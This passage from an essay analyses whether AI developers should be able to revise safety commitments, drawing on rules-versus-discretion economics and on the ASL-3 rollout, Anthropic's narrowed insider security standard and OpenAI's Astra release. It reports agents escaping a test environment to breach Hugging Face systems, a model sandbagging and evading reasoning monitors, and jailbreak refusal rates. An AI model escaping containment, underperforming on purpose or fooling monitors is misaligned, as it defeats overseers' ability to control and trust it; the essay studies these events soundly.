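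Kydland and Prescott's argument holds even when the government is far-sighted and well informed. It would also apply to a company whose leaders are careful and honest, so praising the judgement of Anthropic's leaders does not rebut it. But the argument assumes that the government knows what the good rule is, and the people who wrote the first safety frameworks did not know this.

Rules can allow for some uncertainty. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances, such as never paying for flood relief, from rules that specify in advance how the response will vary. An if-then commitment is the second kind. Part of Habryka's complaint is that a company that means to pause only if its rivals do can write that condition into its policy from the start. Anthropic included a version of this condition in a footnote in 2024. But no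 drafter can list every contingency, and later economists asked how to handle the ones a rule leaves out.

Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, proposes an override that carries a penalty for using it. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker does too little to support output after a shock. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty if it does. In ordinary times dismissal isn't worth the penalty, so the banker can ignore the government. The banker gives way in an extreme shock, when dismissal would be worth the penalty.

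Lohmann's design suits a central bank better than it suits a pause commitment. For a central bank, an extreme shock is a good sign that the usual policy no longer fits. But an override becomes attractive when the rule is very burdensome to follow, and a pause can be very burdensome just when it is needed. A developer that overrides its rule whenever the burden is high enough will drop some mistaken rules, but also some sound ones that happen to apply at a bad time for the developer.

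*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a person who expects to be tempted to spend their savings, but who also expects to learn later how urgently they need the money. Beforehand, the person wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where c is spending, k is savings, θ is the urgency of the need, and U and W measure the satisfaction from spending and saving. When the time comes, temptation lowers the weight they put on savings, so they maximise θU(c) + βW(k), with β less than 1. If an outsider could verify θ, the person could sign a contract that allowed more spending only when the need was urgent, but only the tempted person can observe θ.

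Under certain conditions on how needs vary, the best solution is to require a minimum level of savings and leave people completely free to save more. There is no point in letting people save very little, because they would be spending more than their earlier selves would have approved of even for the most urgent need. The stronger the temptation to spend, compared with how much needs vary, the less freedom the person should have.

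Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected part of this analysis by showing that the best arrangement can include a penalty that is a pure loss, which the original paper had ruled out in some cases. They give the example of savings accounts, many of which charge for early withdrawal. Many customers pay the charge, often because they urgently need cash. The charge discourages casual withdrawals but still lets people get their money in an emergency.

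For a frontier developer, these results favour a minimum set of safeguards that holds whatever rivals do, freedom above that minimum, and perhaps a penalty for going below it. Anthropic's promise to keep its ASL-3 protections resembles such a minimum. But Anthropic can amend it by the same procedure as the rest of the policy, while a saver can put money in an account that a bank controls.

### A worked comparison

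The choice among these arrangements depends on how often rules are mistaken, as an invented example shows. Suppose that dropping a sound rule does society 100 units of harm and keeping a mistaken one does 50. Under a rigid rule, the company cannot drop anything. Under free discretion, it drops all mistaken rules, but also 60 percent of sound ones because they are inconvenient. With a costly exit, it drops 70 percent of mistaken rules and 10 percent of sound ones.

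| Arrangement | Expected loss if 40% of rules are mistaken | Expected loss if 20% are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule | 0.4 × 50 = 20 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 |
| Free discretion | 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 = 48 |
| Costly exit | (0.6 × 0.1 × 100) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 50) = 12 | (0.8 × 0.1 × 100) + (0.2 × 0.3 × 50) = 11 |

The costly exit is best when between about 22 and 77 percent of rules are mistaken. Below that range the rigid rule is better, though only slightly at 20 percent, and above it free discretion is best. So a person who thinks the early frameworks were mostly guesswork can reasonably prefer a costly exit to either a rigid rule or free discretion.

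These results depend on the invented losses. Suppose 40 percent of rules are mistaken. If dropping a sound rule causes a loss of 1,000, because it could lead to a catastrophe, the expected loss is 20 under the rigid rule and 66 with the costly exit. If dropping a sound rule instead causes a loss of 100 and keeping a mistaken one causes a loss of 500, the expected losses are 200 under the rigid rule, 66 with the exit and 36 under free discretion. Karnofsky's view is closer to the second case, since he thinks that a pause by one company could help less careful rivals and discredit the people who warned of danger. Many critics have something like the first case in mind. Some of the disagreement over revisable commitments is therefore about which mistake would be worse.

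The example also assumes that using the exit does not itself harm society, but a broken promise may damage trust in later ones. With 40 percent of rules mistaken, the company uses the exit 34 percent of the time, so each use could do about 23 units of damage before the rigid rule became the better choice. The example leaves out the effect Kydland and Prescott cared about most, that people behave differently in advance when they expect a rule to hold. Including it would favour firmer rules.

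The most doubtful assumption is that the exit mainly removes mistaken rules. If 40 percent of rules were mistaken, and the company dropped sound and mistaken rules alike at a rate of 40 percent, the expected loss would be 36, the same as under free discretion. Making exit difficult does not by itself separate good reasons for dropping a rule from bad ones. It may do so if mistaken rules are easier to criticise in public, so that dropping one embarrasses the company less. Karnofsky wants a similar distinction when he writes that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change any policy for any reason.

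### Making the exit depend on the reason

The timing of a revision may help outsiders judge the reason for it. Mowshowitz thinks it shows more integrity to break a commitment openly in advance than to break it silently later, and he considers a silent change just before a release especially bad. Anthropic changed its policy openly, before it had declared any model to be over the higher thresholds. An early, open revision like this is some evidence that the decision wasn't made in a panic. It is not evidence against a calculated decision, because a company that already knows it will break a promise also has a reason to revise early, when the change will cause less alarm than it would just before a launch. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and that a last-minute change would have sent a much worse signal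 to other developers.

Mowshowitz also says that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to keep a commitment just because it made one, even when that means a senseless pause. He still wants the company to answer for breaking promises, and for making promises it was bound to break, even when breaking them is right. Holding a company to account for every broken promise, whatever the reason, discourages careless promises, but it also penalizes a company that has an excellent reason to revise.

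Outside verification would make it possible to deter revisions more selectively. Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* models a principal who sets limits for an agent who knows more about the situation but always wants to go further than the principal would. If an audit is cheap enough, the best arrangement is a limit with an escape clause. The agent may do anything up to the limit and can ask for an audit if the limit is too restrictive. After the audit, the agent may take whatever action the audited information justifies.

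For a frontier developer, this would mean that outside reviewers had to confirm a rule was mistaken before the company could drop it. The audit would have to be affordable, and the reviewers would need enough access to judge the company's evidence and the power to refuse the change. The outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports cannot block changes to the policy.

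## What developers did when their commitments came due

Anthropic and OpenAI each came close to having a new model ready without the promised safeguards, Anthropic in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI in August 2026 with Astra. Anthropic built the protections against misuse that its policy called for, but narrowed the policy's security standard eight days before the release. OpenAI paused some of its work, released Astra within a month and announced that it would rewrite its framework.

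### Anthropic switches on ASL-3

The RSP required Anthropic to apply ASL-3 safeguards to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the requirement also covered models the company had not yet shown to be far enough below that threshold. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which required refusal training and defences against opportunistic theft of the weights.

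Anthropic began preparing the stronger ASL-3 safeguards before it had a model that needed them. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need them, but the company expected that upcoming models might. Anthropic had ruled out the danger for earlier models but could not do so for Claude Opus 4, which it released with ASL-3 in force on 22 May 2025.

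The main protection against misuse was classifiers that blocked dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. It was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which are single tricks that get a model to answer a series of dangerous questions. Making a weapon takes many steps, so one leaked answer is of limited use. Anthropic planned to use successful attacks to train better classifiers.

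For security, Anthropic required two people to approve access to the weights and allowed staff computers to run only approved programs. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, giving the security team a chance to notice.

Anthropic called the activation "precautionary and provisional" because it had not determined that Opus 4 was over the threshold. The phrase makes the activation sound more voluntary than it was, since unresolved doubt was enough to require ASL-3 under Anthropic's own rule. The label also mattered for Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models. When the forum essay *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of retreating from its early promises, one reader asked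 whether the provisional label meant that Anthropic had changed its commitment without technically breaking it.

Holden Karnofsky says that Anthropic would not have built these protections without the RSP. If he is right, this is the best evidence so far that a revisable commitment can change what a company does. He has inside knowledge of the company but isn't neutral, and outsiders can't observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. The nearest comparison is OpenAI, which set out stronger safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also had a framework, so its actions are consistent with Karnofsky's claim, but they are equally consistent with both companies fearing blame for a biological attack. A developer with equally capable models and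 no framework would make a better comparison.

The activation tested Anthropic's promise to build safeguards but not its promise to pause, because the safeguards were ready when the model was, and Anthropic later described their cost as reasonable.

### Anthropic narrows the security standard

Version 2.1 of the RSP, from March 2025, required ASL-3 security to withstand attackers including criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. It did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company, for example by compromising an insider.

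On 14 May, Anthropic put version 2.2 into force and excluded two kinds of insider from the standard. The old wording had already largely left out the first kind, insiders compromised by a state. The larger change was excluding "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop one of these employees from stealing the weights. It released Opus 4 eight days later.

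Anthropic recorded the amendment in its change log and presented it as minor. It argued that theft of the weights adds little to the risk that a model will help amateurs make weapons, the risk that had triggered ASL-3. It also argued that the dangers of a model able to do a junior researcher's work do not depend on theft.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change on LessWrong just after the release. He suspected that the exclusion covered a large share of the technical staff, and Anthropic had not said how many people had such access. He also pointed out that criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own engineers may also be unable to stop organised criminals, whom the standard still covered. He replied to Anthropic's argument about theft that people may steal a valuable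 model for other reasons, after which it could spread to anyone. His strongest complaint was that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before having to meet it.

In Anthropic's favour, it kept some protection that its policy no longer required. It still required two people to approve access to the weights, which restrains a lone insider. Guarding against every engineer who works with the weights is also very hard for a company whose engineers handle them daily, and Anthropic may have learned how hard only when it tried.

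But the amendment meant that Anthropic never had to show whether its defences met the old wording. It could have released Opus 4 before amending the policy if they did, but otherwise it would have had to delay the model or break the policy. This makes Greenblatt's complaint about timing persuasive, even if the narrower standard is sensible. Anthropic could have answered much of it by publishing how many people the exclusion covered and how far its defences fell short of the previous standard.

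### OpenAI reaches a threshold it had left blank

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

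OpenAI had described the safeguards it wanted for models at the High level, but not for models at the Critical level. It wrote that it would "halt further development" of Critical models until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI did not say who would write the Critical standard, how demanding it would be, or whether anyone outside the company would see it. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called even the High standard "super vague" and found it unclear what level of assurance would suffice. OpenAI could therefore end a halt as soon as it had written a standard it considered good enough. The framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. OpenAI's leaders decide whether safeguards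 meet this requirement, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee.

Before OpenAI had to apply any of this to Astra, agents running on another of its unreleased models broke out of their test environment during a test of hacking ability in the summer of 2026. They compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

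The table shows what OpenAI did next. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the breach | Paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
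| 18 August | Said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold and many other workloads were still paused; announced changes to the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | Published early guidelines for arguing that a training run is safe, and said a framework was in preparation |

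### What OpenAI paused, and why

The Critical threshold never led OpenAI to stop all development of Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week pause to the breach, and afterwards the company continued with smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 7 August it stopped only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, said that some Astra training and testing already met those requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained paused.

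OpenAI held back its largest run for at least ten days, from 18 to 28 August. The hold probably lasted longer, since OpenAI gave no start date. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold did not delay the model OpenAI was about to release. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI nevertheless reported that these steps brought great cost and delay to its research. It also began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, including inside the company, and estimated that such monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power a model uses when it runs. Detectors check the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems for investigation. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

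It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI did because of the framework. A company whose agents had just broken into another company's systems would have had good reason to pause even without a policy. The 7 August restrictions are better evidence that the framework affected OpenAI's decisions, because OpenAI explicitly tied them to the Critical threshold and Astra had played no part in the breach.

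### When OpenAI wrote the missing standard

In its announcements, OpenAI does not say when it adopted a Critical standard or who wrote it. Two texts could be that standard. The earlier is the list of controls from 7 August, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. The other is a passage in *Path to Astra* on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require. Those safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing new exploits or attacking hardened targets, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. The passage describes these aims but gives no pass mark that an outsider could check.

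OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fuller internal Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on this report, and OpenAI's leaders relied on it when they decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The framework prescribes this procedure. But OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it both wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them within four weeks, while the model was awaiting release.

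Accounts differ on who inside OpenAI is responsible for this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says research leaders for each area report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations the leaders can approve or reject, is a separate body.

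OpenAI deserves credit for the designation, because the evidence left room to argue for a lower one. Its own experts had Astra work on a browser and an operating system, and without their guidance the model found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. Its first browser attack took 29 hours and succeeded against a version that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges, against 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company looking for an excuse could have argued that Astra did not yet threaten "many" hardened systems. OpenAI chose the stricter finding, though it did so publicly two days before the release, when the designation was no longer likely to cause a long delay.

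### The terms of Astra's release

OpenAI released Astra widely, with limits on its hacking abilities. A small group of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme received the model first, and paying users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI initially gave a few testers access for advanced security work and planned to extend it to defenders through a scheme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to build a demonstration attack under the ordinary safeguards and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

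The case that these safeguards were sufficient rested mostly on OpenAI's own tests. When attackers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59 percent. OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach with production safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to say that having no failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

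The weakest part of the case was monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. In one experiment, testers told the models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11 percent of Astra's. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better in some tests, and caught every attack on the simulated infrastructure. Still, OpenAI was relying on monitoring as a second line of defence against a model that acts without permission, and this evidence showed that the defence had become weaker. OpenAI was honest to publish it, but the framework gave outsiders no way to say that the evidence should have stopped the release.

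### Whether OpenAI complied or revised

OpenAI followed the framework's procedure for release and applied the safeguards it required during development. Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt depends on how that instruction is read. On a generous reading, OpenAI specified the missing controls on 7 August and stopped everything that fell short of them, so it had no reason to stop the rest. On a stricter reading, it should have stopped developing Astra altogether until it had a complete Critical standard, and it did not. The text gives the generous reading some support, because on 7 August OpenAI had only failed to rule out Critical capability. The stricter reading fits the instruction's purpose better, because a general halt would have given the company time to decide what a Critical model needs before it continued building one.

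OpenAI did not change the framework's wording before it released Astra. The system card uses the 2025 definition of Critical, and none of the August and September announcements invokes the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards when a rival has done so. But OpenAI decided what an unfinished rule meant while applying it. It complied with most of the framework, interpreted the halt leniently, and then promised a revision.

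That revision had not appeared by the autumn. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and the company wrote that it needed an approach extending beyond the current one. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said that the company was still working on a framework to codify this. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described stronger containment, including training environments cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

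If OpenAI's new framework requires a documented safety argument before training continues, it will be stricter than the old one in that respect. But it could also loosen the commitment by dropping the old text's only instruction to stop outright.

### How far the commitments went

Although both companies can rewrite their frameworks at will, the frameworks led them to do expensive work. Neither company ignored a threshold after announcing that a model might have reached it. The frameworks had less influence on how much protection was enough, which the companies decided for themselves. Anthropic adjusted its security standard shortly before applying it, and OpenAI wrote its requirements for a Critical model when it had nearly finished building one.

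None of these episodes involved a very expensive delay. Anthropic had its safeguards ready, and OpenAI's longest documented interruptions lasted a few weeks. Whether either company would hold back a leading model for a year is still unknown.

Three episodes would be too few to prove much even if all had been clear successes. A company that broke such commitments half the time would still keep three in a row one time in eight. These three also come from only two companies, and they are public because the companies announced them. When a developer decides that a model falls just short of a threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguard comes due, so there is no episode to count.

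## Revision because the first version was written in ignorance

Anthropic wrote its first RSP in September 2023 for dangers that did not yet exist. Large language models were then essentially chat interfaces, as the company recalled when it published version 3.0. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out many steps of a task by themselves. Anthropic calls the policy a "living document" and says it always planned to revise it. On this view, a developer may loosen a rule because the people who wrote it knew less than those who now apply it.

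### The case for a living document

A mistaken safety rule can do harm by taking staff, money and goodwill away from precautions that would work better, which is a stronger reason to revise it than the fact that everyone makes mistakes. Karnofsky wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". If a rule demands a lot of work for little safety, he expects safety-minded employees to spend their time on compliance instead of their real priorities. He also expects that colleagues who think the rule is unreasonable will follow its letter and ignore its purpose. A developer that keeps such a rule to look consistent may be making its models less safe.

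Williams and Freund criticise much of version 3.0 but agree with the general point. They doubt that current frameworks will remain adequate, and they warn the industry against settling on one approach too early.

Anthropic found mistakes of this kind within a year. In October 2024, it reviewed its own compliance and reported that its first policy had assumed a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin of growth between the models it tested and dangerous ones. Anthropic could not predict such a margin confidently with its techniques. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its compliance.

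Whoever writes an if-then commitment has to guess what future test results will mean, which capabilities are dangerous, and which safeguards have benefits that outweigh their drawbacks. Each guess can be wrong independently of the others, and each mistake needs a different correction.

### What a test result means

In biology, Anthropic's models passed the easy tests, but nobody could show that the models would help a novice in a real laboratory, a situation Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity".

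*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025. Anthropic employees helped design and run it, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it.

The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, without the classifiers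 that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), and five without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent in the other group, and more of the AI group reached almost every intermediate step. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

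So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since both models and users are improving. By the time the paper appeared, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, several models later than the ones most participants had used.

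Tests on a computer gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The advantage disappeared in one long virology exercise where the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. They suspect this removed the need to search the literature, which is where AI would have helped.

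This evidence supports Anthropic's claim that tests are much harder to interpret than it expected. But the old policy already covered this situation, since unresolved doubt was enough to require ASL-3. The ambiguity instead undermined the hope of persuading governments and other companies to act, because Anthropic could not show them that the danger was real.

Karnofsky answers that precaution was manageable at ASL-3 but would not be at the higher levels, where Anthropic might have to pause for years over a danger it could not demonstrate. He expects a long period in which developers can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. This is a serious difficulty, but it comes as much from the burden of pausing as from the weakness of the tests.

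### Which capability is dangerous

Anthropic has also changed its mind about which abilities to watch. Its first policy used placeholder tasks to test whether a model could work autonomously, and the company soon replaced them. By October 2024 it treated the ability to do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as a checkpoint on the way to more dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research. Version 3.0 described the research threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve.

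Corrections like these are easier to defend than most because a threshold still exists afterwards and outsiders can compare the two definitions, though they may still disagree about the result. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), finds the latest wording for automated research harder to parse but acceptable. He objects to the new threshold for novel biological weapons because it considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts and leaves out other ways it might help. If some of those ways matter, Anthropic has described one danger more precisely but stopped watching for others. To justify the change, it would need evidence that the omitted ways are unimportant.

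### Which safeguard is worth its cost

Karnofsky's best example of a misjudged safeguard comes from the ASL-3 security standard, which led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing theft of its model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He had promoted weight security himself and accepts responsibility for that. He also thinks that even without the limits, Anthropic would probably have met the narrower version of the standard, which doesn't cover attacks by sophisticated insiders.

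He is also unsure whether the policy's main success, the filters against weapons requests, was worth all the effort that went into it.

An author in 2023 could hardly have known any of this, and it would justify replacing one safeguard with another. But outsiders can't easily check it, because they would need to know how much staff time each measure took and what kinds of attack it could stop.

### Whether strict rules distort risk assessment

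Karnofsky felt pressure to place models below the higher thresholds, and Williams and Freund describe the same problem as a perverse incentive that could mislead the public about the risk.

Pressure can lower a risk estimate even when everyone is honest. Suppose a company must stop if the estimated chance that its model has crossed a threshold reaches 50 percent, and the evidence is so vague that a fair assessor could put that chance anywhere between 20 and 60 percent. An estimate of 55 would halt the company's most important project, so colleagues will question it much more closely than they would an estimate of 45. Vaguer tests leave more room for this pressure.

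If fear of a pause had discouraged Anthropic from declaring thresholds crossed, dropping the pause commitment should have made it more willing to declare them. Events since the rewrite provide a rough check. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared a threshold crossed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing in which the company determined that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that the statements can both be true, since the filing is about where the company expects its research to go.

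Anthropic has made other unwelcome disclosures under the new policy. In its August Risk Report, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low and revealed that its bioweapon filters had been off in contractors' chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

These disclosures fit Karnofsky's account, but there are other explanations. Anthropic's models improved a great deal between February and November, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to tell investors about such things. Removing the pause did not make every assessment rigorous, either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey Anthropic cited was of little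 use as evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

If employees are under pressure to place a model below a threshold, another possible remedy is to keep the pause and let outsiders decide where the model falls. Karnofsky considers outside review valuable but experimental, and says it is hard to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. Those are good reasons to introduce outside review gradually, but weaker reasons to remove the pause before trying it.

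Delays may also hurt a company less than its staff fear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay it announced on 30 November. But a short, voluntary delay is much milder than the years-long pause Karnofsky had in mind.

### Correcting a rule and removing it

A developer that misunderstood its tests can improve them or allow a wider margin for error. If it watched for the wrong capability, it can redraw the threshold, and if it chose a poor safeguard, it can switch to a better one. None of these discoveries is by itself a reason to delete the promise to stop when safeguards are missing. Mowshowitz considers the main change in version 3.0 to be that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. To justify that change, Anthropic needs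 a further claim about competitors and governments, for example that pausing alone would achieve nothing.

The news site Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. But Karnofsky says the rewrite was mainly about learning from design flaws. In his view, the poor prospects for regulation were already known by then.

But Karnofsky also says that getting careful companies to slow down unilaterally was never one of his goals for these policies. He was surprised by how firmly people believed the first RSP was binding, and by how much that affected planning inside the company. That experience can explain why he wanted to redraft the policy, but not his objection to a unilateral pause, which came earlier.

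Ignorance can also be a reason for more caution. A developer that cannot tell how close a model is to a threshold can act sooner, and some of what Anthropic learned supported doing so. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it make several attempts or reason step by step. Leaving these out can make a model look weaker than it is, although Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. When it could not establish the sixfold buffer, Anthropic could have required a larger margin, but it relied on rough predictions and noted the problem in the new policy.

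Defenders of living documents can accept all this, since they want rules tightened or loosened according to the evidence. The record of revisions should then include both kinds of change.

### The direction of the errors

If the first authors were ignorant but had no leaning either way, they would have made some rules too strict and others too lax. Later corrections would loosen the policy about as often as they tightened it. Suppose a developer makes twelve independent changes, each equally likely to go either way. There are 4,096 possible sequences, of which 299 contain nine or more loosenings, so the chance of such a lopsided record is about 7 percent. It would not prove bad faith, but simple ignorance would be a poor explanation for it. (The measured share of real changes that weaken frameworks comes up later, with comply-or-explain rules.)

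The calculation assumes that the changes are independent, but changes made in the same rewrite often have the same cause. Suppose the twelve changes come from four rewrites of three changes each, and all the changes in a rewrite go in the same direction. Then nine or more changes are loosenings whenever at least three of the four rewrites loosen the policy, which happens 31 percent of the time.

Counting changes also gives each one the same weight. Anthropic's log lists many additions, such as the extra channels for reporting violations that the company gave staff in March 2026. But Anthropic also loosened the pause commitment and the part of the security standard that covered sophisticated insiders, either of which could have held back a model.

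An honest company might loosen its commitments more often than it tightens them because it is easier to notice that a rule is too strict than that it is too lax. Staff run into an overly strict rule every week, whereas a lax one may cause no trouble until there is an accident. A company that corrected every mistake it noticed would gradually weaken its policy without anyone intending to.

Karnofsky says the first versions were too strict. The drafters worked out what would keep the risk very low and derived the safeguards from that, without first checking whether a company could achieve them. He had assumed that companies would object to anything unachievable. If he is right, honest corrections should mostly loosen the commitments. If three out of four corrections do, then a set of twelve would include nine or more loosenings about 65 percent of the time, and such a record would need no special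 explanation.

This is plausible, but it describes a different kind of mistake. Anthropic has concluded that one company cannot, or should not, bear the burden of strong safeguards alone. It has not discovered that they are unnecessary for keeping risk low, since it still recommends very demanding standards to the whole industry.

Commercial pressure would also produce a run of loosenings, so the number of them cannot settle which explanation is right. Other evidence could help.

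| Evidence | If the first version was too strict | If commercial pressure is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| When rules loosen | After new findings, whatever the launch schedule | Shortly before a rule would delay a model |
| Which rules loosen | Those with little safety benefit | Those that cost the most, whatever their benefit |
| Which rules tighten | Any that prove too lax, even if this delays a product | Mostly those that cost little |
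| Where the freed staff and money go | To better safeguards | To building more capable models |

The evidence on timing is mixed. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it took effect, so the rewrite does not look like a reaction to an imminent launch. But Anthropic narrowed its insider standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic has also tightened its standards even when doing so slowed it down. The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He says no incident prompted the delay, and he considers six weeks very substantial when leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company concerned only with keeping up would probably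 not have waited, although Nolan notes that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community. Anthropic made this decision nine months after the rewrite, so it is better evidence of the leaders' priorities in November than of their reasons for loosening the policy in February.

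## Infeasible commitments and the principle that ought implies can

In defending version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the strong protections in its earlier policy "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". If so, it seems unfair to blame the company for dropping them, since nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.

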